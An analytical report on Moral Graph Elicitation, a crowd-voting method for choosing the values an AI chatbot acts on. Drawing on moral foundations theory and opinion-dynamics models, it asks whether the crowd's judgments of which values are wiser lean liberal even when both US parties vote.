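# Liberal–Conservative Asymmetries in Which Values Crowds Rate as Wiser

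## How crowds are asked which value is wiser, and what moral foundations are

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on goals and values that people can endorse. In much of that work, the companies that build the systems choose the values. Some researchers would rather ask the public. Under one of their proposals, people judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation. The combined answers of several hundred people could determine which values a chatbot acts on, and when.

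Votes on which value is wiser are harder to interpret when the crowd is politically mixed. Psychologists who study American politics find that liberals base their moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. If the two sides weigh moral concerns differently, a majority vote could reflect an idea of growing wiser that both sides share, or one that only the winning side holds.

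The proposal, called Moral Graph Elicitation, produces a moral graph, a network of values in which an arrow from one value to another means that people judged the second wiser in a stated context. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method and its first trial, with 500 Americans recruited to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

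### From a scenario to a values card

The process begins with a scenario in which a user sends a chatbot a message that has no obvious right reply. The trial used three scenarios. A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. Someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Each participant picked one scenario and told an interviewing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

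Most people respond with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the chatbot keeps asking. It may ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a time when the participant lived by it. If that fails, it asks about somebody the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, gives the example of the slogan "Her body, her choice", which may reflect a concern that people have to live with the decisions they make.

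The chatbot tries to elicit a list of things the person attends to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend needs a place that is open and allows a certain intimacy. The chooser cherishes only the intimacy, so only that criterion counts toward a value.

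The chatbot turns the list into a values card with a title, a short summary and a few lines on what to attend to. A single word, such as honesty, can yield several cards. The trial's designers show one about matching one's claims to the evidence, another about how listeners might misread one's words, and a third about the bodily sensations a speaker uses to judge whether the words feel true.

Software also merges duplicates. It compares each new card with a pool of existing ones, and treats two cards as the same value if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things. If it finds a match, the participant sees the older card and says how well it fits. If not, the new card joins the pool. Since the pool starts empty, the first person to express a value largely determines the wording that everyone else votes on.

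### What "wiser" means, and how people vote on it

A set of value cards gives a chatbot no guidance when two of them conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues reject letting people settle such conflicts by voting for their favorite value. They argue that people's values depend on context and improve with experience, and that averaging them would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

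Participants compare values using a particular definition of "wiser". One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The new value may clarify what mattered in the old one, an idea taken from Taylor, or balance the old one with other important concerns, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Simply coming to care about something else is a "shift in focus" and does not count. A change is a gain if the people considering it recognize it as one, so the results depend heavily on who those people are, and the definition appeals to no final standard of right and wrong.

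One result from the trial shows the definition at work with little politics in it. Chatbots often meet a contested question with a bulleted list of viewpoints. Participants judged it wiser to help the user find human mentors or explore the options, and wiser still to help the user think critically about the various viewpoints. The point of the list is to stop one view from crowding out the others. Someone who can weigh and criticize each view already has what the list was meant to provide, so the new value clarifies the old one. Few people in either party would object to that. (A wary reader may still notice that independent criticism ends up above the guidance of mentors, an order that someone who prizes tradition might have reversed.)

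Participants compare values by reading stories about people who moved from one value to another. A language model first groups value cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a given pair, it writes down what both values are about, what the first value left unclear, and how each item on the first value's list carries over to the second's. It then uses these notes to write a transition story, a short first-person account by someone who used to live by the first value and now lives by the second. A short phrase gives the context, such as "When advising someone in distress". Each participant reads three stories, chosen for their closeness to the participant's own value, and says whether the person in each story became wiser.

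The voters therefore react to a story that a model wrote to suggest the kind of gain the definition describes, rather than applying the definition directly. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes voters more likely to read "wiser" as intended but does not guarantee it, and that GPT-4's biases can enter through the stories.

### From votes to arrows, and from arrows to winners

Two accounts exist of how votes become an arrow. In the 2024 paper participants could answer yes, no or not sure, and an arrow required a majority who agreed that the move was a gain. The Meaning Alignment Institute, in its first report, lists a fourth answer, that the two values are unrelated or parallel concerns, and sets a stricter test. It discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. It also discards an arrow whose answers have high entropy, a measure of how scattered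 they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i. H is zero when everyone gives the same answer. With four possible answers, its maximum is 2, reached when people split evenly among them.

Neither test takes party into account. Suppose fifty Democrats and fifty Republicans read the same story, and forty of the Democrats but only twenty of the Republicans say that the person became wiser. That is a 60% majority, so the simpler rule adds an arrow to the graph even though most Republicans did not endorse it. Under the stricter rule, the result depends on the other thirty Republicans. The arrow would probably be left out if they said the person became less wise, but it might be included if they were only unsure. A bridging rule, which accepts a result only when groups that usually disagree both support it, would exclude the arrow either way. The institute considered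 such a rule but thought it unnecessary because it had found that Democrats and Republicans agreed on many upgrades without one.

The last step picks the winning values for each context using PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. An earlier design document, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, explains the reasoning with an example of three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice trusts Betty's judgment on this subject, so it may be reasonable to count Alice as backing Carla's value too, even though nobody asked her about it.

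In the usual formula, the score of a value v is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

where the sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, N is the number of values, and d is a constant, commonly 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score evenly among all of them. Take a graph with just two arrows, from Alice's value to Betty's and from Betty's to Carla's. The scores come to about 18 percent for Alice's value, 34 for Betty's and 47 for Carla's. Betty's and Carla's values have one incoming arrow each, and a simple count would call them tied. PageRank puts Carla's well ahead, because the arrow that reaches it comes from a value that itself has support.

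This is how the method is meant to lift up uncommon but good values. It would also magnify a political tilt. If each step along a chain slightly favors one side's ideals, those small tilts add up in the final value.

### The five foundations

Whether such a tilt is likely depends on what liberals and conservatives care about. Moral foundations theory is the best-known account of this. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators developed it because they objected that psychologists had mostly equated morality with justice, rights and welfare, leaving out much of what conservatives, and many people outside the West, treat as moral. They therefore looked for virtues that recur across many cultures and have a plausible evolutionary explanation.

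*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) sorts the five moral foundations into two groups. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, protect individuals. Care is concern for people who are weak or suffering, and fairness covers reciprocity, justice and rights. The binding foundations, which are loyalty, authority and purity, hold groups together. Loyalty covers patriotism, sacrifice for the group and watchfulness against traitors. Authority covers obedience, respect and the duties that leaders owe to those below them. Purity, or sanctity, draws on disgust and the wish to master bodily desires. Later versions of the theory add liberty as a candidate foundation and separate proportionality, the idea that rewards should match what people contribute, from equality.

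Graham and colleagues describe moral foundations, which are not themselves values, as sources of intuition that make some virtues and stories easier to learn than others. A values card about heeding one's elders would draw on the authority foundation, but someone has to match each card to a foundation before the theory can predict which of two values a crowd will rate as wiser.

The standard instrument is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), by the same three psychologists. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). One care item is whether somebody looked after a weak or vulnerable person. In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements, again from 0 to 5. One authority item is that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each foundation has six items,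 so scores run from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Moderates already score highest on the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, so a crowd could favor these two even without its liberals.

### How liberals and conservatives differ

The 2009 paper contains four studies. In the first, 1,613 adults who had signed up at a research website rated the relevance of fifteen considerations. In the second, 2,212 Americans rated relevance and also judged concrete statements. In the third, Graham and colleagues asked more than 8,000 people how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog in the head (a violation of care) or renounce their citizenship (a violation of loyalty). In the fourth, they counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, and raters who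 did not know the source judged the most telling words in context. The broad pattern in all four studies was that liberals put care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly.

The original paper plots the averages as lines on a graph. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) later printed the numbers for the second study's respondents. The bottom row gives each group's average across the five foundations.

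| Foundation | Relevance, liberals | Relevance, conservatives | Agreement, liberals | Agreement, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 3.04 |
| Average of the five | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.63 | 2.99 |

These respondents were volunteers, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one, so the exact figures do not describe the whole country. Researchers dispute the size of the gap and its cause. For example, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026) traces moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm.

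### Absolute ratings and relative priorities

Readers can treat the scores in the table as absolute ratings or as relative priorities, and the two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the vote. An absolute rating is the raw score, while a relative priority is the score minus the same person's average across all five foundations.

Liberals and conservatives have the same overall average on the relevance items, 3.03, so they differ only in the relative weight they give each foundation. Conservatives rate care at 3.43, which is lower than the liberal rating but still the highest conservatives give on these items. Care is 0.97 above the average for liberals and 0.40 above it for conservatives, while authority is 0.59 below the average for liberals and 0.15 below it for conservatives.

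In the money study, once Graham and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness. The absolute gap on those foundations had closed and slightly reversed, but the relative gap remained because conservatives also wanted much more money than liberals did to violate loyalty, authority or purity.

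Relative weight also underlies the claim in *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) that fairness makes up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth of it for conservatives. The fractions come from moral breadth, the number of foundations a person treats as relevant to right and wrong, which the paper put at two for liberals and five for conservatives as a first approximation. In later ratings, the difference is much smaller. Fairness accounts for about 25 percent of the liberals' total relevance score and about 21 percent of the conservatives'. Liberals rate the binding foundations lower, but still well above zero.

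When people vote on a transition story, an absolute rating suggests whether a voter will welcome the new value at all, and conservatives' absolute ratings give them little reason to reject a value built on care. Relative priority suggests whether the voter will feel that something important has been left behind. As a crude rule, suppose that people call a move wiser whenever they rate the new value's foundation above the old one's. For a move from authority to care, this rule gives different forecasts for the same respondents depending on which half of the questionnaire is used. On the relevance items, both groups would approve, because liberals rate care 1.56 points above authority and conservatives rate it 0.55 above. On the agreement items, liberals would still approve, by 1.14 points, but conservatives would not, because they rate care 0.60 lower than authority.

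The two bodies of research also sort people differently. Graham and colleagues measured ideology by having respondents place themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, while the moral graph trial reported its political results by party. Ideology and party don't always match. For example, more than a thousand people in the money study called themselves libertarians. They may back the Republican Party for economic reasons, but their pattern across the foundations looked more like liberals' than conservatives'. The conservative averages in the table are therefore only a rough guide to how a group of Republicans would judge a story.

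## The view that both parties converge on the same wiser values

The questionnaire scores give some reason to expect Republicans and Democrats to split over certain transition stories. The moral graph's designers expect agreement instead and think their trial supports them. In its first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that the two parties came to agree on the values a chatbot should use when someone asks about abortion, although they still disagreed about abortion itself.

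### Slogans and the values behind them

Klingefjord and colleagues believe that most political conflicts over values involve at least one thing that isn't a value. Someone who says "Defund the Police" or "Abortion is Murder" takes a position but doesn't name anything they attend to in their own choices. The researchers call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and the institute calls such positions ideological commitments.

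A person's commitments don't reliably show what they value. One person may oppose hierarchy at work because she wants powerless people to get a hearing. Another may oppose it because he agrees with the economist Friedrich Hayek that large hierarchies are inefficient. A third may oppose it because his friends do. People who share a slogan can therefore hold different values, and people with opposed slogans may hold values that don't conflict.

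The abortion scenario shows how this could work. A value behind the left's slogan "pro-choice" might be to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda on her. A value behind a possible rule on the right, to follow the word of a religious leader, might be to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The slogan and the rule call for opposite advice, but a chatbot could act on both values in the same reply.

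The Meaning Alignment Institute makes a similar point about the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Their answers differ, but the survey doesn't ask what ways of living they think science or faith protects. The institute suspects that answers to that question would overlap much more.

Of all the first messages about abortion in the trial, a language model rated one participant's as the most ideological. It said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. During the interview, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare in college and being too frightened to think about other people or the consequences. Under the resulting values card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for conversations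 with fellow Christians, but the card omits this condition. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's relationship with her faith and her personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as an example of the process reducing ideology twice, first in the interview and then in the vote.

The argument about slogans is persuasive but incomplete, because recognizing a value is easier than ranking it. A Democrat can see the point of wise mentors, and a Republican the point of a choice made without pressure, but they may still disagree about which of the two a person would leave behind as they grew wiser. The arrows in the graph depend on that ranking.

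### Contexts, and values that neither side started with

Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because people have different situations in mind. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that one person may live in a city and another in a small town, or one may be single and another have a family of twelve. If each value comes with the context it suits, differing values can stay in the graph without contradicting each other. The graph can also leave two values unranked. In the parenting scenario, participants did not rank igniting a child's curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because each seemed important in its own way.

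When two values conflict in the same context, the designers hope to find a third that includes both. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of honesty and tact. Respect for the person one is talking to covers both and helps explain when to be blunt and when to hold back. A Republican and a Democrat might start from different values and each find the same third value wiser than their own. Neither would have to admit that the other was right, which should make agreement easier than in a vote between their two values.

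The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't expect its method to work for every question. It built the method for problems that have a good answer for everyone, not for struggles over which group gets power. In a power struggle, it expects each group to call its own value more comprehensive. The two groups' arrows would then point in opposite directions, forming a cycle. The institute suggests removing those arrows and settling the dispute by some other means.

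The institute also has a reason to think that a minority's values can be rated wisest. People with unusual experience, such as a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner or a rabbi or pastor who is good at consoling children, often know something others have missed. Other participants might read such a person's values card and see that it improves on what they would have done. If so, a crowd with a liberal majority could rate a value from a conservative congregation as the wisest.

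The trial offers one example of a minority's value rising in rank. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As more votes came in, it rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. This suggests that experience can matter more than the number of direct votes. But liberals would probably have welcomed a value about autonomy in an abortion case from the start, so we can't tell from this example whether a value based on a conservative minority's experience would also rise.

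### What 500 Americans agreed on

The team recruited 500 people, matched to the US population, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card.

The designers published two sets of figures, one under each of their two rules for turning votes into arrows.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, March 2024 |
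|---|---|---|
| Rule for an arrow | Few votes for the opposite direction, and little scatter among the answers | A majority says the person became wiser |
| Size | 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider | 85 values and 100 arrows |
| Disagreement | 2 candidates dropped because voters disputed the direction | Unresolved conflicts left out about 4% of the time; one small cycle, whose arrows the team ignored |

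The two sets of figures can't describe the same graph, because dropping 2 of 71 candidates leaves at most 69 arrows. The later count may be higher because a simple majority is an easier test to pass. The 2 in 71 figure also covers only disputes about direction. The institute did not report how many other candidates failed due to overly scattered answers.

By either count, hardly any of the candidate arrows drew a substantial vote in each direction, even though the team asked people about abortion and the Capitol riot. This is the best evidence for convergence, and it deserves some weight.

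The 71 candidate pairs aren't a fair sample of the value pairs on which the parties might differ, because GPT-4 had already selected them as plausible upgrades and described each move as a gain. The lack of cycles is also weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, since a majority can establish an arrow despite one party's objections. Even if that party lost every vote, its losses would not create a cycle.

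Each arrow also received few votes. Five hundred people judging three stories each would give 1,500 answers. Spread evenly, that is 15 answers for each of the 100 arrows, or about 21 for each of the 71 candidates. If a third of the participants were Republicans, a typical arrow would have five to seven Republican answers, so it would be hard to tell a real party difference on any single arrow from chance.

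Even if everyone agreed on which of two values is wiser, that judgment might not be politically neutral. Some of the published upgrades look neutral enough. In the abortion scenario, for example, participants thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition, and it seems unlikely that either party would object to that on partisan grounds.

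The best-known upgrade from the parenting scenario, from instilling discipline in a child to igniting curiosity, is less clear. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both values serve something like a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is the better way to reach it. A parent who values discipline because it helps children achieve can accept this. But some parents think a ten-year-old should obey because children owe their parents respect. For them, this explanation describes only a shift in focus. Respect for parents belongs to the authority foundation, which conservatives weight more heavily than liberals do.

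Believers could also disagree about whether the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth" is a gain in wisdom. Some may see the personal version of faith as deeper, while others may think that putting conscience at the center gives up the obedience that mattered most. Klingefjord and colleagues did not sort their 85 values by moral foundation or count how many arrows ran from the binding values to the individualizing ones. The level of agreement they reported is compatible with a graph that leans strongly liberal or one that doesn't lean liberal at all.

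### The search for shared third values

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values in the interviews but in many instances agreed on a third value. To confirm this, the institute searched the data for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and both judged value C wiser than the one they had voted for. It marked the shared values in blue on its online map of the graph.

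The report mentions "many instances", but not how many there were or how many there could have been. This matters because one Republican and one Democrat are enough to make a match. Suppose that only 30% of Republicans would approve of the move from A to C, and that six Republicans read the story. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, so the search would usually find an agreeing Republican even for a move that most Republicans reject.

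The two voters also answered different questions. The Republican compared C with A, and the Democrat compared C with B. Neither had to consider the value the other had started from. C also doesn't have to lie between A and B. It could be a refined version of the Democrat's value that one Republican happened to like, or the other way around. The search shows that some people from different parties endorsed the same value. It can't show that both parties moved toward a middle position, or that most members of either party endorsed it.

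### How participants felt about the process

Klingefjord and colleagues surveyed participants on a five-point scale and counted the top two answers as agreement. By that measure, 89.1% felt well represented, 75.2% gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% learned something about other people's values. In its earlier report, the institute wrote that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. It also described the gain in respect as respect for people across the political divide, although by its own account the survey question was about other participants in general.

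The team ran two comparison studies on Pol.is, a platform where people write statements and vote on each other's. Each study had 300 Americans, again matched to the population. The moral graph process scored higher on every question the team compared.

For the fairness question, each participant saw their own value beside two neighbors in the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% said it had. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues write that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own in 89% of cases. This is a stronger claim, because someone can accept their value's position as the result of an honest vote and still think it should have ranked higher.

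The Meaning Alignment Institute described some party differences in words, without percentages:

- Both parties overwhelmingly endorsed the values they submitted and voted for, Republicans more strongly than Democrats.
- Republicans were also more likely to find the process personally clarifying.
- Both sides gained respect for other participants, Democrats more so.
- Both would trust the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT, especially Republicans.
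- Both thought their own contributions would probably make it into that version.

These answers count against the idea that Republicans felt the process was pushing liberal values on them. If anything, they seem to have liked it more than Democrats did. But satisfaction is a poor way to detect a political lean. Each participant saw only three stories and a small part of the graph, so a tilt spread across 100 arrows would have been almost impossible to notice. A Republican could also answer "no" to all three stories and still sincerely report that the interviewer had listened well. The designers did not publish a count of Republicans' votes on the upgrades, which is needed to show how Republicans judged them.

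The institute cautions that participants were judging only the process, since nobody had yet used a chatbot trained on the results. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether people who began with ideological language felt less well represented by the end, and found no correlation. A language model had rated participants' first messages for slogans, sweeping judgments about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. A slogan from the left would score as high as one from the right, so this result gives little information about differences between the parties.

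Party breakdowns were feasible at the time. The trial was one of ten projects funded under the same OpenAI program, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) includes a breakdown from another, Collective Dialogues, whose team sought chatbot guidelines that polarized groups would both support. Every guideline it produced with US participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. This demonstrates cross-party agreement more directly than anything published about the moral graph, although it concerns support for policies rather than judgments of wisdom. OpenAI also reported that in some projects, people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and therefore more enthusiastic about how models behave. A similar effect could have raised the survey scores of the Prolific participants.

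### The claim since the trial

*Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025) places the moral graph in a larger program to align AI systems and human institutions together. Edelman and colleagues repeat the argument about slogans with new examples. "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" can signal membership in a political tribe or stand for complicated views about community safety or child welfare. A system that stores only the text cannot distinguish between these uses.

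They also respond more generally to the suspicion that the method takes sides. They say they want to specify how values are structured and leave open what people value, much as a grammar constrains how sentences are built but not what people say. That describes the aim fairly, but whether the method achieves it depends on details such as how the interviewer and the stories treat a value like obedience, because some values can still satisfy a rule about form more easily than others.

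Edelman and colleagues present no new evidence about party. They cite the 2023 trial and report that 89% of participants agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This wording is broader than the survey question, which was about the position of one value. They list as an open question whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations.

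In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to run a larger, worldwide trial with 100 scenarios instead of three, and estimated that it would need $50,000 to pay participants and run the models. Later work relied more on data generated by models. The institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned to train a model on synthetic data and have crowd workers evaluate it, but his closing note on the grant gives no results. The institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, and describes its training data as synthetic conversations about values.

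None of this adds Republican or Democratic votes. The Meaning Alignment Institute's listed posts for 2025 and early 2026 are about markets, institutions and the character of AI models, and none announces a second trial. The institute released the data from the first trial, including information about the participants, so other researchers may be able to separate the 2023 votes by party.

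## The view that the judgments lean liberal even when both parties vote

The moral graph could have a liberal lean even if separating the 2023 votes by party were to show that most Republicans had approved of most of the arrows. A liberal lean means that the graph's upgrades run from binding values to individualizing values more often than the reverse, and the term doesn't imply that this direction is right or wrong. On this view, the lean can arise because liberals rank the two kinds of value firmly while conservatives hardly rank them at all, so Democrats don't need to outvote Republicans.

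### A firm preference and a weak one

In the averages that Graham and colleagues published in 2012, liberals rate care and fairness 1.43 points higher than loyalty, authority and purity on the relevance items, while conservatives rate them only 0.40 points higher. On the agreement items, the gap is 1.69 points for liberals and only 0.04 for conservatives.

Votes count equally no matter how strongly people feel, but a firm preference still affects the result by making members of a group vote alike. If 100 liberals split 85 to 15 and 100 conservatives split evenly, the combined result is 135 to 65 for the liberals' side, because the conservatives' votes cancel out. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives therefore doesn't balance the result unless the conservatives favor the other side just as heavily.

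A rough calculation shows how the questionnaire gaps could translate into votes. It assumes that people's gaps follow a bell curve around their group's average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and that anyone with a gap above zero approves of a move from a binding value to an individualizing one. About 85% of liberals and 61% of conservatives would then approve based on the relevance items, and 89% and 51% based on the agreement items. The standard deviation is a guess, but a smaller one would raise these figures.

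### A model of how opinion drifts

The mechanism comes from research on public opinion, not AI. In *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, Eriksson and Strimling (2015) tried to explain why Americans had become more liberal on issues such as same-sex relations while the share calling themselves liberal had not grown. They proposed that conservatives are open to more kinds of argument because they hold a broader range of moral values.

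They illustrate this with two imaginary people who hear arguments about same-sex marriage. One finds only harm relevant to right and wrong, and the other finds both harm and purity relevant. An argument that a ban harms people could persuade either, but an argument that such marriages are impure could persuade only the second. The second person can therefore change sides in either direction, while the first can change only toward supporting same-sex marriage.

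To show how the one-sided listener might hear the purity argument, Haidt and Graham imagine a neighbor who opposes cable television because the cables offend the god Thoth and give off "theta waves". Nobody would recognize this as a reason, even a weak one. They think liberals often hear appeals to loyalty, authority and purity in this way. The comparison is exaggerated, since liberals give these foundations middling relevance scores rather than zeros, but a difference in degree is enough for the model.

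Eriksson and Strimling assume a very large population in which everyone is either liberal or conservative and either for or against some position. "For" fits the liberal pattern of moral foundations better, and "against" fits the conservative one. Three quantities govern how people switch:

- Position-change bias, P, compares how easily arguments move people in the two directions. For liberals, it is the chance that an argument against converts someone who is for, divided by the chance that an argument for converts someone who is against. For conservatives, the fraction is the other way up. A value of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means that people rarely leave their group's typical side.
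- Group-exposure bias, G, is the chance of hearing and caring about an argument from the other group, divided by the same chance for one's own group. A value of 1 means that people listen to both groups equally.
- Influentiability, I, is how readily people change their minds at all. It affects the speed of change but not the final result.

Let L be the share of liberals who are for, and C the share of conservatives who are for. A liberal who is against may meet a liberal who is for, which happens in proportion to (1 − L) × L, or a conservative who is for, in proportion to (1 − L) × C × G. Both meetings can add to L. A liberal who is for may likewise meet opponents from either group, but P scales down the effect of those meetings. Adding the gains and subtracting the losses gives the change in L over a short time:

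change in L = I × [(1 − L)(L + G·C) − P·L·((1 − L) + G·(1 − C))]

The equation for conservatives has the same form, except that their P scales down moves toward "for":

change in C = I × [P·(1 − C)(C + G·L) − C·((1 − C) + G·(1 − L))]

Each group has its own P, G and I. If conservatives weigh both kinds of argument equally, their P is 1, and most of the second equation cancels out:

change in C = I × G × (L − C)

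Conservatives' opinions then move toward liberals' opinions. When conservatives argue among themselves, as many switch one way as the other, so only contact with liberals produces a net change. Liberals switch to "for" more easily than they switch away from it. Both groups therefore drift toward "for" until everyone holds that opinion, though no conservative has become a liberal.

Real conservatives presumably have some bias of their own. The table gives long-run results for four sets of assumptions that Eriksson and Strimling simulated, with percentages calculated from their formulas. Neither group has an exposure bias unless the table lists one. The last column assumes the two groups are equal in size.

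| Assumptions | Liberals for | Conservatives for | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal position-change bias (P = 0.5 for both) | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Stronger liberal position-change bias (P = 0.25) | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Equal position-change bias, but conservatives listen half as much to liberals (G = 0.5) | 47% | 15% | 31% |
| Stronger liberal position-change bias, and conservatives listen half as much to liberals | 86% | 35% | 61% |

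The first row shows when the drift toward the liberal position fails. If conservatives resist liberal arguments as firmly as liberals resist conservative ones, each group mostly keeps to its own side. If conservatives resist more firmly, the population drifts toward the conservative position. The drift can also fail if conservatives hear far less from liberals than liberals hear from them. Eriksson and Strimling suggest that a conservative media monopoly or organized punishment for voicing liberal opinions could cause this. They therefore expect the liberal drift mainly in countries with free speech and varied media. The last row shows that a stronger liberal position-change bias can outweigh an equally large difference in exposure.

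The model omits differences between members of a group, and people in it change sides only in response to moral arguments, not because their friends have. Eriksson and Strimling reply that conformity would alter the pattern only if it were stronger in one group. They knew of no direct test of whether conservatives have the weaker position-change bias, but Jansson and Strimling (2025) have since run a persuasion experiment on the question, reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*.

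In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) predicted that if discussion moves liberals in one direction and has little net effect on conservatives, then liberals who often talk about politics should hold more liberal opinions than liberals who rarely do, with no such pattern among conservatives. In two large US surveys, liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more often had about 13% higher odds of holding the opinion that the theory favors. Among conservatives, the odds hardly changed in one survey and were about 6% lower in the other. These results fit the theory, but the surveys measured discussion only once, and liberals who often discuss politics may differ in other ways from those who rarely do.

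The 2022 paper also revised the list of arguments that both sides accept to cover harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If the revised list is right, values about personal autonomy, which were prominent in the abortion scenario, should benefit from the same mechanism as values about care.

### From discussion to a single vote

In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling calls the pattern "a built-in moral tilt in the debate". Moral graph participants each judge three stories once and don't debate one another. The drift in the model takes many rounds of persuasion, so it can't happen within a 15-minute session.

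The difference in what people are open to may carry over, because a transition story works much like an argument for the value it ends with. If liberals readily accept stories that end in care but seldom those that end in obedience, while conservatives are open to both, the votes will lean liberal even without any discussion.

In a hypothetical example, equal groups of liberals and conservatives read a story about someone who moves from a binding value to an individualizing one. Among liberals, 85% say the person became wiser, as do 55% of conservatives. The total is 70%, so the graph gets an arrow. The same people then judge the reverse story, from the individualizing value to the binding one, and exactly those who rejected the first story accept this one. That gives 15% of liberals and 45% of conservatives, or 30% in total, so the graph gets no reverse arrow. The finished graph therefore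 doesn't show that nearly half of the conservatives preferred the binding value.

When two groups are the same size, the overall percentage is the average of their percentages. With 85% of liberals agreeing, a bare majority requires more than 15% of conservatives to agree, and a two-thirds majority requires more than about 48%. The table compares these rules with a bridging rule that requires a majority within each group.

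| Conservatives who say "wiser" | Total | Reverse story | Simple majority | Two-thirds rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 50% | No arrow | No arrow | No arrow |
| 30% | 57.5% | 42.5% | Arrow | No arrow | No arrow |
| 45% | 65% | 35% | Arrow | No arrow | No arrow |
| 55% | 70% | 30% | Arrow | Arrow | Arrow |

In the second and third rows, liberals outvote conservatives, and a stricter rule would block those arrows. But the arrow in the last row passes every rule in the table, and recruiting more conservatives would block it only under the two-thirds rule. If the crowd were 70% conservative, the total would be 64%, which is below two-thirds but still a clear majority. Even an all-conservative crowd would approve the move with 55%.

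Party balance would matter more if conservatives leaned slightly against the move, but perhaps less than one might expect. If 45% of conservatives approved, liberals would need to make up only an eighth of the crowd for a majority to approve.

The stricter rule in the first report on the trial might exclude some of these arrows, since 30% of all voters in the example preferred the opposite direction. The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only 2 of its 71 candidates for such opposition, so either its cutoff was loose or opposition was usually smaller than in the example. The judgments could still lean liberal where opposition was low, because conservatives who withheld approval may have been unsure rather than opposed.

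The convergence view and the lean view imply much the same results for the trial, including few disputes and many arrows that both parties accept. On the convergence view, this is because the two sides have discovered a better value together, while on the lean view it is because conservatives have accepted a value that they like and that liberals strongly prefer.

### Why a bridging rule may not help

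The institute described its graph as "a bridging result, but without any bridging math". Adding the math would remove arrows that most conservatives reject. But it would also select for whatever the two moralities have in common, which is mainly care and fairness according to the questionnaire results.

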